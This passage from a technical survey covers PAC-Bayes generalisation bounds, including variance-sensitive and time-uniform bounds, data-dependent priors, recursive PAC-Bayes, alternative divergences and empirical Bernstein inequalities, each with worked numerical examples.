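Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound for the training loss uses the larger proxy, which has squared losses in place of squared deviations. Half of that proxy is computable, but the other half is the expected squared loss on a new example, which is unknown. If all predictors in the posterior have a training loss near 0.20 and the two halves are equal, the proxy is five times larger and the penalty is 0.034, which is still below the kl bound but loses most of the advantage.

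The derivation works with any canonical pair, not just the Efron–Stein proxy, provided that the pair exists for every predictor separately. For a plain average, Delyon's weights of one third and two thirds cut the proxy to 0.01/n and the penalty to 0.0106. This is the best of these figures, but two thirds of the proxy is still the unknown variance.

### Ville's inequality and all sample sizes at once

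A learner often checks a bound as data come in and stops when the bound looks good enough. The guarantees so far do not cover this, because each holds with probability 1 − δ at one sample size fixed beforehand. Stopping at a favourable moment causes the same problem as choosing λ after seeing the data.

Haddouche and Guedj remove the restriction by using Ville's inequality instead of Markov's. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. The proof has the gambler stop when the fortune first exceeds 1/δ. Stopping cannot raise the expected fortune above 1, so applying Markov's inequality to the stopped fortune gives the bound.

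In the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound, the fortune after n examples is

Z_n = E_π[exp(η·Σ_i (L(h) − ℓ_i) − (η²/2)·Σ_i ((ℓ_i − L(h))² + V(h)))].

Each new example multiplies the exponential by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1 by the Bercu–Touati lemma. This is true for every h, and the prior does not depend on the data, so Z_n is a supermartingale. Change of measure then brings in the posterior at each sample size. Applying the result with η = λ and η = −λ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all posteriors simultaneously,

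|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/(λn) + (λ/2)·E_ρ[(1/n)·Σ_i (ℓ_i − L(h))² + V(h)].

The learner may use a different posterior at every n, but λ must be chosen before seeing any data and stay the same for all n. With λ fixed, the last term does not shrink as n grows, so the bound levels off. Letting λ depend on n restores convergence, but the guarantee then covers only one sample size. Haddouche and Guedj mention λ = 1/√n as an example. This choice gives the right rate, but in the running example the penalty would be 0.54, because λ would be much too small for a KL divergence of 50.

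They also observe that Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound is slightly tighter because it amounts to theirs with an optimised λ, which they cannot choose from the data. Gaussian averaging gets around this obstacle too. Z_n is a supermartingale for every η, and an average of nonnegative supermartingales is another one. Let W_n(ρ) be the posterior average of Σ_i ((ℓ_i − L(h))² + V(h)). Then, for all n and ρ simultaneously,

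n·|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| ≤ √(2(W_n(ρ) + y²)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln(1 + W_n(ρ)/y²))).

This is the central bound written for sums instead of averages. In these units the recommended y = 1/n becomes y = 1, which doesn't depend on the sample size. The penalty of 0.015 therefore holds for every n simultaneously, with no further penalty. The following table compares the two methods, using the KL divergence and both variances from the running example and the fixed λ that is best for n = 10,000.

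| Sample size | Fixed λ = 0.73 | Gaussian average, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0147 | 0.0150 |
| 100,000 | 0.0081 | 0.0048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0015 |

We cannot simply drop the logarithm, because the random walk from the previous section is certain to reach 3√t eventually. With y = 1 and δ = 0.05, the boundary from Gaussian averaging is about 3.9√t after 10,000 steps and 4.5√t after a million. This growth is enough to keep the walk below the boundary forever with probability at least 95 per cent.

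*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) also gives a version of Haddouche and Guedj's theorem without a free λ, for losses with a bounded second moment. This version uses squared losses, so a large mean loosens it, as above.

### A common recipe

Replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's also works in many other cases. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) had already derived many classical inequalities for single functions this way, including those of Hoeffding, Bernstein, and Bercu and Touati. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, added change of measure to obtain PAC-Bayes versions. A time-uniform bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

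Their main theorem requires a random process P_t(h) for each predictor h, where t counts the examples. If exp P_t(h) never exceeds a nonnegative supermartingale with initial mean at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and ρ,

E_ρ[P_t(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ).

The remaining step is to find a suitable process. Using the logarithm of the integrand in Z_n gives Haddouche and Guedj's theorem. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's theorem fits this approach too, though Chugg and colleagues remark that time-uniformity adds little there, since a general function of n examples has no value until all n have arrived. This limitation doesn't apply to a training loss, which has a value at every sample size.

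The kl bound needs a different argument, because it applies a convex function to the training loss. Chugg and colleagues reverse time, so that the sample shrinks by one example at each step. In expectation, the average loss then stays constant and a convex function of it never decreases. A counterpart of Ville's inequality applies to such sequences. The resulting bounds hold either from a chosen sample size onwards with no loss of tightness, or at all sample sizes but looser by a constant factor and a term that grows like ln ln t. Bounds based on forward supermartingales, including all the self-normalised ones here, hold at all sample sizes with no loss of tightness.

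λ can also vary from example to example, as long as each λ_i depends only on earlier examples. A learner can then estimate the variance along the way and adjust λ. This works if the expected loss stays the same over time, because the bound is on an average of the losses weighted by λ_i.

They use Gaussian averaging too, for losses with subgaussian tails (no heavier than those of a normal distribution). Their printed result is too small, however. If σ_i is the subgaussian parameter of loss i and β the variance of the normal distribution for λ, direct integration gives

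Σ_i E_ρ[L(h) − ℓ_i] ≤ √(2(s/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln s)), with s = 1 + β·Σ_i σ_i².

The paper's version has (s/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln s) under the root. For one predictor and one normally distributed loss with σ = 1, β = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that would put the threshold at 4.2 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds this with probability 10⁻⁵, which is ten times δ, so the bound needs a correction. The corrected bound matches McAllester's constant instead of improving on it by the factor of √2 that the paper states.

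### When the examples depend on each other

As with a single predictor, the argument only requires each term to have mean zero given the past. Haddouche and Guedj therefore state their theorem for martingales, which are sums of such terms, and let the examples depend on each other in any way. For a forecaster, L(h) becomes the expected loss on day i given the history up to day i − 1, and V(h) becomes the conditional variance on that day.

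The guarantee now compares the losses of the past n days with what one should have expected on those same days, so it covers the future only if the conditional expectations are stable. Chugg and colleagues similarly warn that the mathematics requires no conditions on the data, but the bounds may be meaningless when the data or the losses are badly behaved.

Haddouche and Guedj also let the prior change after every example, using the data so far. Each step then adds its own KL divergence to the bound.

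Haddouche and Guedj's application to multi-armed bandits shows how hard it can be to remove the unknown quantities. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees only the reward of the chosen one. Dividing that reward by the probability of the choice gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimates depend on earlier rounds because the probabilities do. To get an explicit bound for unbounded rewards, they control the observed squares with Markov's inequality. This puts a factor of 1 + 2K/δ under the root, where an earlier theorem for bounded rewards has e − 2. With ten actions and δ = 0.05, the factors are 401 and 0.72, so the bound is about 24 times wider. The bound also holds at only one sample size. They call the approach naive and leave finding a better one as an open question.

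*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) comes closer to a computable bound for processes that restart from time to time. In a queue, for example, a new cycle begins whenever the line is empty. Observations within a cycle may be strongly dependent, but the cycles are independent copies of each other. If cycle j has length T_j and the losses lie in [0,1], the sum of L(h) − ℓ_i over that cycle has mean zero and is at most T_j in absolute value.

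Two complications arise. Cycles can be arbitrarily long, so the proof treats those longer than a cut-off u separately. And the number of cycles in n observations is random, so the proof stops the supermartingale at the first cycle that ends after time n. If D is the total length of the completed cycles, the main part of their PAC-Bayes bound is approximately

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (n/(λD))·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) + (λ/(2nD))·Σ_j T_j²,

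where L̂(ρ) averages over completed cycles and the last sum leaves out cycles longer than u. Among the correction terms only one is unknown: the mean of T_j counted only when T_j exceeds u. It does not depend on the predictor, so a learner can ignore it when searching for the best posterior. A numerical guarantee still requires some limit on it. If long cycles are exponentially rare, this term is of order (ln n)/n and hardly matters. If the probability of a cycle longer than t falls only like t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the term can be as large as the main part of the bound.

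This bound normalises by the observed cycle lengths rather than by the spread of the losses, so it adapts to dependence but not to low variance. For independent data, every cycle has length 1 and the variance proxy is 1 for every predictor. The penalty in the running example would then be about 0.107, twice McAllester's.

Dependence can quickly increase this penalty, as in one of Banerjee and Alquier's examples. Customers arrive in each time slot with probability p, and each needs two slots of service. At p = 0.4, the mean cycle length is 3, but the mean squared length is 63. The variance proxy per observation is therefore 63/3 = 21, and with a KL divergence of 50, the penalty at n = 10,000 would be at least 0.47.

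### PAC-Bayes in reverse

In the results above, self-normalised inequalities serve to prove PAC-Bayes bounds. The reverse also works, and it is useful for vectors.

Consider a linear regression in which the learner chooses each input x_k after seeing earlier outcomes, as in some bandit problems. Let ε_k be the noise in outcome k, and let s = Σ_k ε_k·x_k and Q = Σ_k x_k·x_kᵀ. The error of the fitted weights depends on s, and Q records how much information the inputs provide in each direction. For subgaussian noise with parameter σ and any fixed positive definite matrix Γ, a widely used inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011) states that with probability at least 1 − δ

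sᵀ(Q + Γ)⁻¹s ≤ σ²·[ln(det(Q + Γ)/det Γ) + 2·ln(1/δ)].

The standard proof averages over a Gaussian, as above, but in several dimensions. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (Ziemann, 2024) replaces this step with a PAC-Bayes argument that treats vectors v as predictors. With σ = 1, the exponential of vᵀs − ½·vᵀQv has mean at most 1 for every fixed v. The prior is normal with mean 0 and covariance Γ⁻¹. The posterior can depend on the data, so it is chosen to be normal with mean (Q + Γ)⁻¹s and covariance (Q + Γ)⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two gives the logarithm of the determinants, and the remaining terms cancel.

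In one dimension, with Γ = y², this is exactly the bound that Gaussian averaging gives for a single predictor. Gaussian averaging over λ is thus equivalent to a PAC-Bayes bound in which λ has a prior and a posterior. Applying change of measure to the pair (h, λ) gives the central bound in a single step.

The PAC-Bayes route has an advantage when the exponential inequality holds only for limited v, as with Bernstein's. A normal distribution is then unsuitable because it puts mass on every v, and integrals over a bounded region are awkward. Ziemann instead uses uniform distributions over ellipsoids. If the posterior ellipsoid lies inside the prior one, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their volumes. The actual noise variance can then replace σ², up to a factor close to 1. For noise between −1 and 1 with variance 0.01, the variance is a hundredth of the value that Hoeffding's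 lemma gives. But the posterior ellipsoid fits inside the prior one only with enough data in every direction or strong enough regularisation.

Chugg and Ramdas extend the method to a broad class of tail conditions. They recover the inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with the same constants, without requiring Q to be known one step ahead. They also prove a self-normalised empirical Bernstein inequality for bounded vectors, which they describe as the first without a separate factor for the dimension, although the determinant can still grow with the dimension. For general tails, their bound is looser, and it is infinite until the variance matrix has full rank. In simulations with 20 dimensions, a bound based on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue was tighter than theirs below about 200 observations. With more data, Chugg and Ramdas's bound was tighter when the determinant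 grew slowly and looser when it grew fast.

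## What the KL divergence charges for, and how the prior changes it

In the running example, the KL divergence contributes 50 of the 58.3 in C = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ). The bound includes this term because it holds for all posteriors at once, which lets the learner choose one after seeing the sample. If the learner had to choose its posterior before seeing the data, it could use the same distribution as the prior, and the divergence would be zero.

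### The price of a late choice

With countably many predictors, if ρ puts all its mass on one predictor h, then KL(ρ‖π) = ln(1/π(h)). Under a uniform prior on M predictors this is ln M, the same as in a union bound. A divergence of 50 therefore corresponds to picking one predictor out of e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ equally likely ones. Alquier notes that the learner can lower the divergence for some predictors by giving them more prior mass, but this raises it for others because the masses must add up to 1.

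A continuous prior, such as a Gaussian, gives each point zero mass. The divergence of a posterior concentrated on one weight vector is then infinite, so the posterior has to spread over a region. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region R and renormalised, the ratio ρ/π equals 1/π(R) everywhere in R, and KL(ρ‖π) = ln(1/π(R)). The divergence therefore grows as the prior mass of R shrinks.

### Wide and narrow posteriors

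The Gaussian formula from the first section has one term for moving the centre and another for changing the width. When the posterior's standard deviation s is much smaller than the prior's, halving it adds about ln 2 per weight to the divergence, or about 14 for the 20 weights of the regression. A wider posterior has a smaller divergence, but its predictors fit worse. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and random directions, and the weight vector m has an average squared error of 0.19, with a variance of 0.0022 across examples. Noise of standard deviation s on the weights then adds s² to the training loss and about 0.76s² + 2s⁴ to the sample variance. At s = 0.1, these formulas reproduce the running example.

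| Posterior width s | KL | Training loss | Sample variance | Bound using variance | McAllester-type bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142 | 0.190 | 0.0022 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| 0.02 | 82 | 0.190 | 0.0025 | 0.200 | 0.258 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 0.193 | 0.0041 | 0.203 | 0.253 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.254 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 0.230 | 0.036 | 0.249 | 0.277 |

The fifth column uses Bernstein's inequality with C in place of ln(1/δ), assuming the true variance equals the sample variance. Clipping has little effect at these widths, so the table omits it. The learner can try all five widths after training and keep the best one without loosening the bound, because the KL term already accounts for that choice.

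The variance-based bound is smallest near a width of s = 0.02, whereas the McAllester-type bound is smallest between 0.05 and 0.1. A narrower posterior has a lower variance, which reduces how much the additional KL increases the variance-based bound.

### How KL and variance combine

The penalty in the fifth column is

√(2VC/n) + bC/(3n).

Variance and complexity multiply inside the square root, so halving either has the same effect on that term. With a variance of 0.01 instead of the worst-case 0.25, a C of 58 makes the term only as large as a C of 2.3 would in the McAllester-type bound.

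The second term does not shrink with the variance. In the running example, it exceeds the first only when the variance falls below b²C/(18n) ≈ 0.0003. With a KL divergence of 1,000, however, the two terms would be 0.045 and 0.034. Once C reaches 3n, the second term alone is as large as the greatest possible loss, and the bound is useless even at zero variance. This matters for neural networks. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, observe that the complexity term in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments grew substantially with the sample size, which makes the bound shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

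### The posterior that minimises the bound

For a λ fixed in advance, one can find the best posterior exactly. Let q̂(h) be the second moment of a predictor's losses on the sample, that is, the average of their squares. A lemma of Mhammedi and colleagues leads to the following bound for losses in [0,b] and 0 < λ < n/b. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + c·q̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ,

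where c = (n/(λb²))·(−ln(1 − λb/n) − λb/n) is slightly more than λ/(2n) when λb/n is small. Everything on the right is computable.

Apart from the KL divergence, the right-hand side is linear in ρ. Let g(h) = L̂(h) + c·q̂(h), and define

ρ*(h) = π(h)·exp(−λg(h))/Z, with Z = E_π[exp(−λg(h))].

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

E_ρ[g(h)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = (KL(ρ‖ρ*) − ln Z)/λ.

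Only KL(ρ‖ρ*) depends on ρ, and it is zero when ρ = ρ*. The best posterior is therefore ρ*, a Gibbs distribution that weights predictors by their training loss plus a multiple of their second moment. Without the second-moment term, ρ* is the Gibbs posterior that Alquier derives from the range-based bound.

Predictors A and B from the first section both have a mean loss of 0.20, but their second moments are 0.20 and 0.05. In the running example, λ = 3,500 is a good choice and gives c ≈ 0.23. With equal prior mass, A would then match B's weight only if A's training loss fell from 0.20 to 0.172. When every loss is 0 or 1, the second moment equals the training loss, so the extra term only rescales λ and never changes which predictor ranks higher.

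λ now affects the predictions as well as the bound. Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it is unlikely to perform well in practice. The Gibbs posterior can also be hard to sample from. A common alternative is to minimise the same bound over Gaussian posteriors only, which Alquier identifies as a form of variational approximation.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, had earlier proposed a similar penalty for choosing a single predictor. Their method minimises

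L̂(h) + τ·√(V̂(h)/n)

for some τ ≥ 0. The square root corresponds to a penalty that is linear in the variance but has an optimised λ: the smallest value of λV/(2n) + K/λ is √(2VK/n). For M predictors, minimising their confidence bound amounts to setting τ = √(2·ln(2M/δ)).

They ask why one should reject the more variable of two predictors with the same training loss, since that loss is as likely to be too high as too low. They answer by comparing excess risk, the gap between the true loss of the chosen predictor and that of the best one. If the best predictor has zero variance, the excess risk of their method shrinks like 1/n, while that of plain training-loss minimisation can shrink only like 1/√n.

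Penalising variance helps only when the best predictor itself has low variance, as a comparison of two predictors shows. The first has a loss of ½ on every example. The second has losses of 0 or 1 with mean 0.505, so at n = 10,000 its training loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 and is lower than the first predictor's with probability 16 per cent. Variance penalisation with τ = 3 adds 0.015 to the second predictor's score, which reduces the probability of choosing it to about 3 in 100,000. If its mean were 0.495, the second predictor would be the better one, but the penalised method would still reject it 98 per cent of the time.

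### Priors learned from part of the data

A learner can reduce the KL divergence by choosing a prior close to the posterior. The proof only requires the prior to be independent of the data used to evaluate the bound. The learner can therefore split the sample, learn the prior from the first part and evaluate the bound on the second, an idea from Ambroladze and colleagues (2007). The posterior may still depend on all the data.

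Suppose that training on 5,000 examples gives a prior with the same width as the posterior, 0.1, and that the remaining data move each weight by only 0.05. The KL divergence is then ‖m − m′‖²/(2s²) = 2.5, where m′ is the centre of the prior. The McAllester-type penalty drops from 0.054 to 0.032, even though only 5,000 examples are left for the bound. Splitting the sample in half lowers the penalty here if the divergence falls from 50 to about 21 or less. But a narrow prior makes the divergence large if its centre is far from the posterior's. If each weight moved by 0.15, the divergence would be 22.5 and the split would make the bound slightly worse.

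The proof fails if the learner uses the same data to choose the prior and to compute the bound. Consider a billion independent predictors that guess at random, each with a true loss of 0.5. On 10,000 examples, the best of them has a training loss of about 0.47. If the learner could put the whole prior on that predictor after seeing the data, the KL divergence would be zero and the McAllester-type bound would be 0.49, below the true loss. With a uniform prior, the divergence is ln(10⁹) ≈ 21 and the bound is 0.51. Rivasplata and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential moment E_S E_π[exp f(h,S)]. The two averages can be swapped when the prior is fixed, but a prior that depends on the sample can favour the predictors for which the exponential is large.

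Some priors depend on the sample so weakly that one can still bound this moment. For example, a prior is ε-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any set of predictors by a factor of at most e^ε. By a result of Dziugaite and Roy that Rivasplata and colleagues generalise, such a prior adds

nε²/2 + ε·√((n/2)·ln(4/δ)) + ln 2

to the KL divergence. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this costs 2.7 for ε = 0.01, but 65 for ε = 0.1, more than the whole divergence in the running example.

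Mhammedi and colleagues use both halves of the sample without giving up any examples. They learn a prior π₁ from the first half and a prior π₂ from the second, and evaluate the posterior on each half against the prior from the other one. Adding the two results gives

kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂) + ln(2n/δ²))/n.

The published bound has δ instead of δ². Combining the halves with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives δ², because the same sample can produce large deviations in both. The denominator is again the full n, but there are now two divergences. If they are equal, the right-hand side is exactly that of the kl bound with one held-out half. The advantage is that L̂(ρ) averages over all n examples and the result depends less on one particular split.

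Related methods are now used for majority votes, in which many classifiers vote on each prediction. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a bound for which the learner splits the data in two, trains a set of voters on each part, and evaluates each set's weights on the other part. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) extends this to guarantees for a single set of voting weights drawn from the posterior.

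### Recursive PAC-Bayes

With a held-out prior, the bound depends on how many examples remain but not on how many were used to learn the prior, whether 50 or 5,000. Seldin calls this a leak because a learner that repeatedly updates its prior loses information about the prior's reliability each time.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid the leak by splitting the loss. Let π₀ be a prior chosen without data, π₁ a distribution learned from the first part of the sample, and ρ the final posterior. For any number γ,

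L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π₁)] + γL(π₁).

The learner bounds L(π₁) by treating π₁ as a posterior relative to π₀. This step can use all n examples because a posterior may depend on any part of the data. To bound the bracket, the learner treats π₁ as a prior and uses only the second part of the sample. The procedure becomes recursive if the learner splits the first part again and bounds L(π₁) in the same way.

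The bracket requires a bound that is tighter when variance is low. If the two classifiers make mostly the same mistakes, the difference between their losses varies little, but this does not tighten the kl bound. With losses of 0 or 1, the difference ℓ − γℓ′ takes only four values: −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1. Wu and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of three yes-or-no variables, each indicating whether the difference exceeds a particular threshold, and apply the kl bound to each variable.

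They tested the method with neural networks on two sets of 60,000 training images each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with γ = ½ throughout. The "informed" methods in the table use half the data for the prior. One of them also measures losses relative to a fixed reference predictor.

| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound | Fashion-MNIST: test error | Fashion-MNIST: bound |
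|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Informed prior and reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

Two steps give a looser bound than the informed prior with a reference predictor, but eight steps give the tightest bound and the lowest test error on both data sets. In the eight-step run, the batches grow from 469 images to 30,000. On MNIST, the KL divergence between successive distributions falls from about 1,850 in the second step to about 18 in the last. The early steps have loose bounds, but each later step halves their contribution, so the first step's bound of 0.612 adds only 0.005 to the final 0.158. The last step's own term contributes 0.074, so with γ fixed at ½, adding steps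 alone cannot shrink the bound to the test error.

### Divergences other than KL

The KL divergence comes from one particular change of measure, and other inequalities lead to other divergences. The chi-squared divergence is χ²(ρ‖π) = E_π[(ρ/π − 1)²]. Writing E_ρ[φ] as E_π[(ρ/π)·φ] and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_ρ[φ(h)] ≤ √((χ²(ρ‖π) + 1)·E_π[φ(h)²]).

With φ(h) = |L(h) − L̂(h)|, the mean of φ² over samples is V(h)/n. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

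|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| ≤ √((χ²(ρ‖π) + 1)·E_π[V(h)]/(nδ)).

This bound requires only a finite variance, so it is useful for heavy-tailed losses. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) points out that a learner who knows an upper limit on the variance can also minimise such a bound over posteriors.

This bound has three serious drawbacks. It contains 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), which is 20 instead of 3 at δ = 0.05, and 1,000 instead of 7 at δ = 0.001. The variance is averaged over the prior, so concentrating the posterior on low-variance predictors does not reduce the variance term. The chi-squared divergence is also always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a KL divergence of 50 implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 5 × 10²¹.

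The Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(ρ‖π) = (1/(α − 1))·ln E_π[(ρ/π)^α],

connects the two: it tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. The polynomial dependence on δ is a consequence of applying Markov's inequality to a power of the deviation rather than its exponential. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, recover ln(1/δ) with chi-squared and related divergences for bounded and subgaussian losses. When they assume only a bounded variance, the polynomial dependence remains.

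Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, found a divergence that improves on KL while keeping the logarithm of 1/δ. With r = ρ/π, it is

D_ZCP(ρ,π;c) = E_π[|r − 1|·√(ln(1 + c²(r − 1)²))],

named after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning inspired it. For losses in [0,1], with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all n and ρ simultaneously,

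L(ρ) − L̂(ρ) ≤ (√2·D_ZCP(ρ,π;√(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(ln(2√n/δ)))/√n.

Up to logarithmic factors, D_ZCP is at most √(KL·TV) + TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to the same set of predictors. TV never exceeds 1, so the new divergence is never larger than √KL in order of magnitude. It is much smaller when the posterior leaves most of the prior's mass in place. Suppose there are two predictors, and the posterior gives probability 0.01 to one whose prior probability is about exp(−10,000). The KL divergence is then close to 100, but its product with TV is about 1.

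Ordinary training seldom produces a posterior like this. In the running example, the posterior occupies a tiny region of the prior, so TV is almost 1. The new bound then gives a penalty of about 0.26 at the same confidence level, nearly five times McAllester's, because its constants are larger. Even with the held-out prior above, where the KL divergence is only 2.5, TV is 0.74.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove a version that uses the sample variance. Its complexity term is of order KL·√TV rather than KL·TV, apart from logarithms. In the example with two predictors, this term would be about 10 instead of 1, still well below the KL divergence of 100. They leave open whether the extra factor can be removed.

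### How the cost grows for Gibbs posteriors

The size of the complexity term needed depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. A Gibbs posterior gives the best trade-off between fit and KL divergence, with value −(ln Z)/λ, where Z is the average of exp(−λg) over the prior. If g is the excess loss over the best predictor and λ is proportional to n, then Z is roughly the share of the prior with an excess loss below 1/n. In a regular model with d weights, the excess loss is quadratic around a single minimum, so this region is a ball of radius about 1/√n. Its share of the prior shrinks like n^(−d/2), so the complexity term −ln Z grows like (d/2)·ln n. For 20 weights and 10,000 examples, this is 92. The Gaussian formula gives a similar KL divergence, 96, for a posterior of width 1/√n = 0.01.

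Many models are not regular, because different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x when the correct prediction is always zero. Every point on either axis of the (a,b) plane minimises the loss, and the share of the prior with a small excess loss shrinks only like (ln n)/√n. The KL divergence therefore grows like ½·ln n, rather than ln n as it would for a regular model with two parameters. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, replaces d/2 for such models with a number κ, the real log canonical threshold, which is never larger than d/2.

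Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, turn this into a bound at finite sample sizes. With high probability, the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

(κ·ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀)/n,

where C₀ does not depend on n. They assume that the fluctuations of the excess loss are controlled by its mean, so that predictors close to the best one also have losses close to its losses on individual examples. This holds, for instance, for squared error with bounded predictions and subgaussian noise. For a neural network with rectified linear units, κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that can represent the truth, however large the trained network is.

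Wang and Yang's other main example is matrix completion, which reconstructs a table from some of its entries. For a table with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and true rank 2, a model that multiplies two factors of inner dimension 10 has 10,200 parameters. κ is only 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the parameter count. At n = 10,000, κ·ln n is about 10,000, but their limit on C₀ is of order 102,000 times a logarithm, which is far larger. The learner also doesn't know the true rank, on which κ depends. The result therefore explains how slowly the penalty can grow with n, but it doesn't give the learner a numerical guarantee.

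## Replacing the true variance with the sample variance

Bernstein's inequality and the self-normalised bounds above still contain the unknown true variance V(h). If losses have no upper limit, no sample can rule out a large variance, because one rare and enormous loss may account for most of it. If they lie in [0,1], as they do from here on, the sample variance seldom falls far below the true one, and a second inequality can limit the shortfall. The definition that suits this purpose is

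V̂(h) = (1/(n − 1))·Σ(ℓ_i − L̂(h))²,

where dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the mean exactly V(h).

### How far the sample variance can fall short

If a single predictor h is fixed in advance and ℓ and ℓ′ are its losses on two independent examples, then (ℓ − ℓ′)²/2 has mean V(h). Splitting the sample into n/2 pairs therefore gives n/2 independent estimates of V(h), each between 0 and ½. By Hoeffding's inequality, V(h) exceeds their average by at most ½·√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Seldin sets this argument as an exercise, with a margin twice as large. The margin does not shrink with the variance. When this bound on V(h) is substituted into Bernstein's inequality, the margin falls under the square root and adds a term of order n^(−3/4), which dominates when the variance is close to zero.

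Maurer and Pontil do better by showing that a small sample variance is hard to disturb. Let Z = nV̂(h), and replace the loss on example k with any other value in [0,1]. Then Z can fall by at most

d_k = (1/(n − 1))·Σ_j(ℓ_k − ℓ_j)²,

the mean squared distance between ℓ_k and the other losses. No d_k exceeds 1, and Maurer and Pontil prove that d_1² + … + d_n² ≤ (n/(n − 1))·Z. Probabilists call a function with these two properties self-bounding, because its own value limits its sensitivity to single examples. For a typical sample of 10,000 losses of predictor B, Z is about 100 and the sum of squares is about 55. Nearly all of that comes from the 125 examples with a loss of 1.

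A known tail bound for self-bounding functions then gives

P(V(h) − V̂(h) > s) ≤ exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2V(h))).

The variance in the denominator makes the difference: the smaller V(h) is, the more accurately the sample measures it. Solving for the standard deviation gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√V(h) ≤ √V̂(h) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

### The empirical Bernstein inequality

Bernstein's inequality can fail, and so can the bound on the standard deviation. If each has a failure probability of δ/2, both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and every ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). Substituting one into the other yields

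L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2·V̂(h)·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The constant 7/3 is the sum of the 1/3 in Bernstein's inequality and the 2 that comes from estimating the standard deviation. Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from the sample, so the bound is fully empirical.

For predictor B, with a sample variance of 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.0036. Bernstein's inequality with the true variance gives 0.0025 and Hoeffding's gives 0.0122, so having to estimate the variance adds little to the penalty here. The last term also protects against the problematic samples described earlier. If a predictor has a loss of 1 on one example in a hundred, and a sample of 100 contains none of those examples, the sample variance is zero but the last term is 0.087, well above the true loss of 0.01.

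Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, had published an inequality of this kind two years earlier. They used it in a bandit algorithm that takes into account how much each action's rewards vary. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, gives a refined version. With x = ln(2/δ)/n, it reads

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2x(V̂(h) + x)) + x·(1/3 + √(1 − 3V̂(h))),

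where V̂(h) now has n in the denominator. For predictor B this gives 0.0033, slightly less than Maurer and Pontil's bound. Splitting the first root to get the same form as theirs would raise the constant in the last term to about 2.75, against their 2.33.

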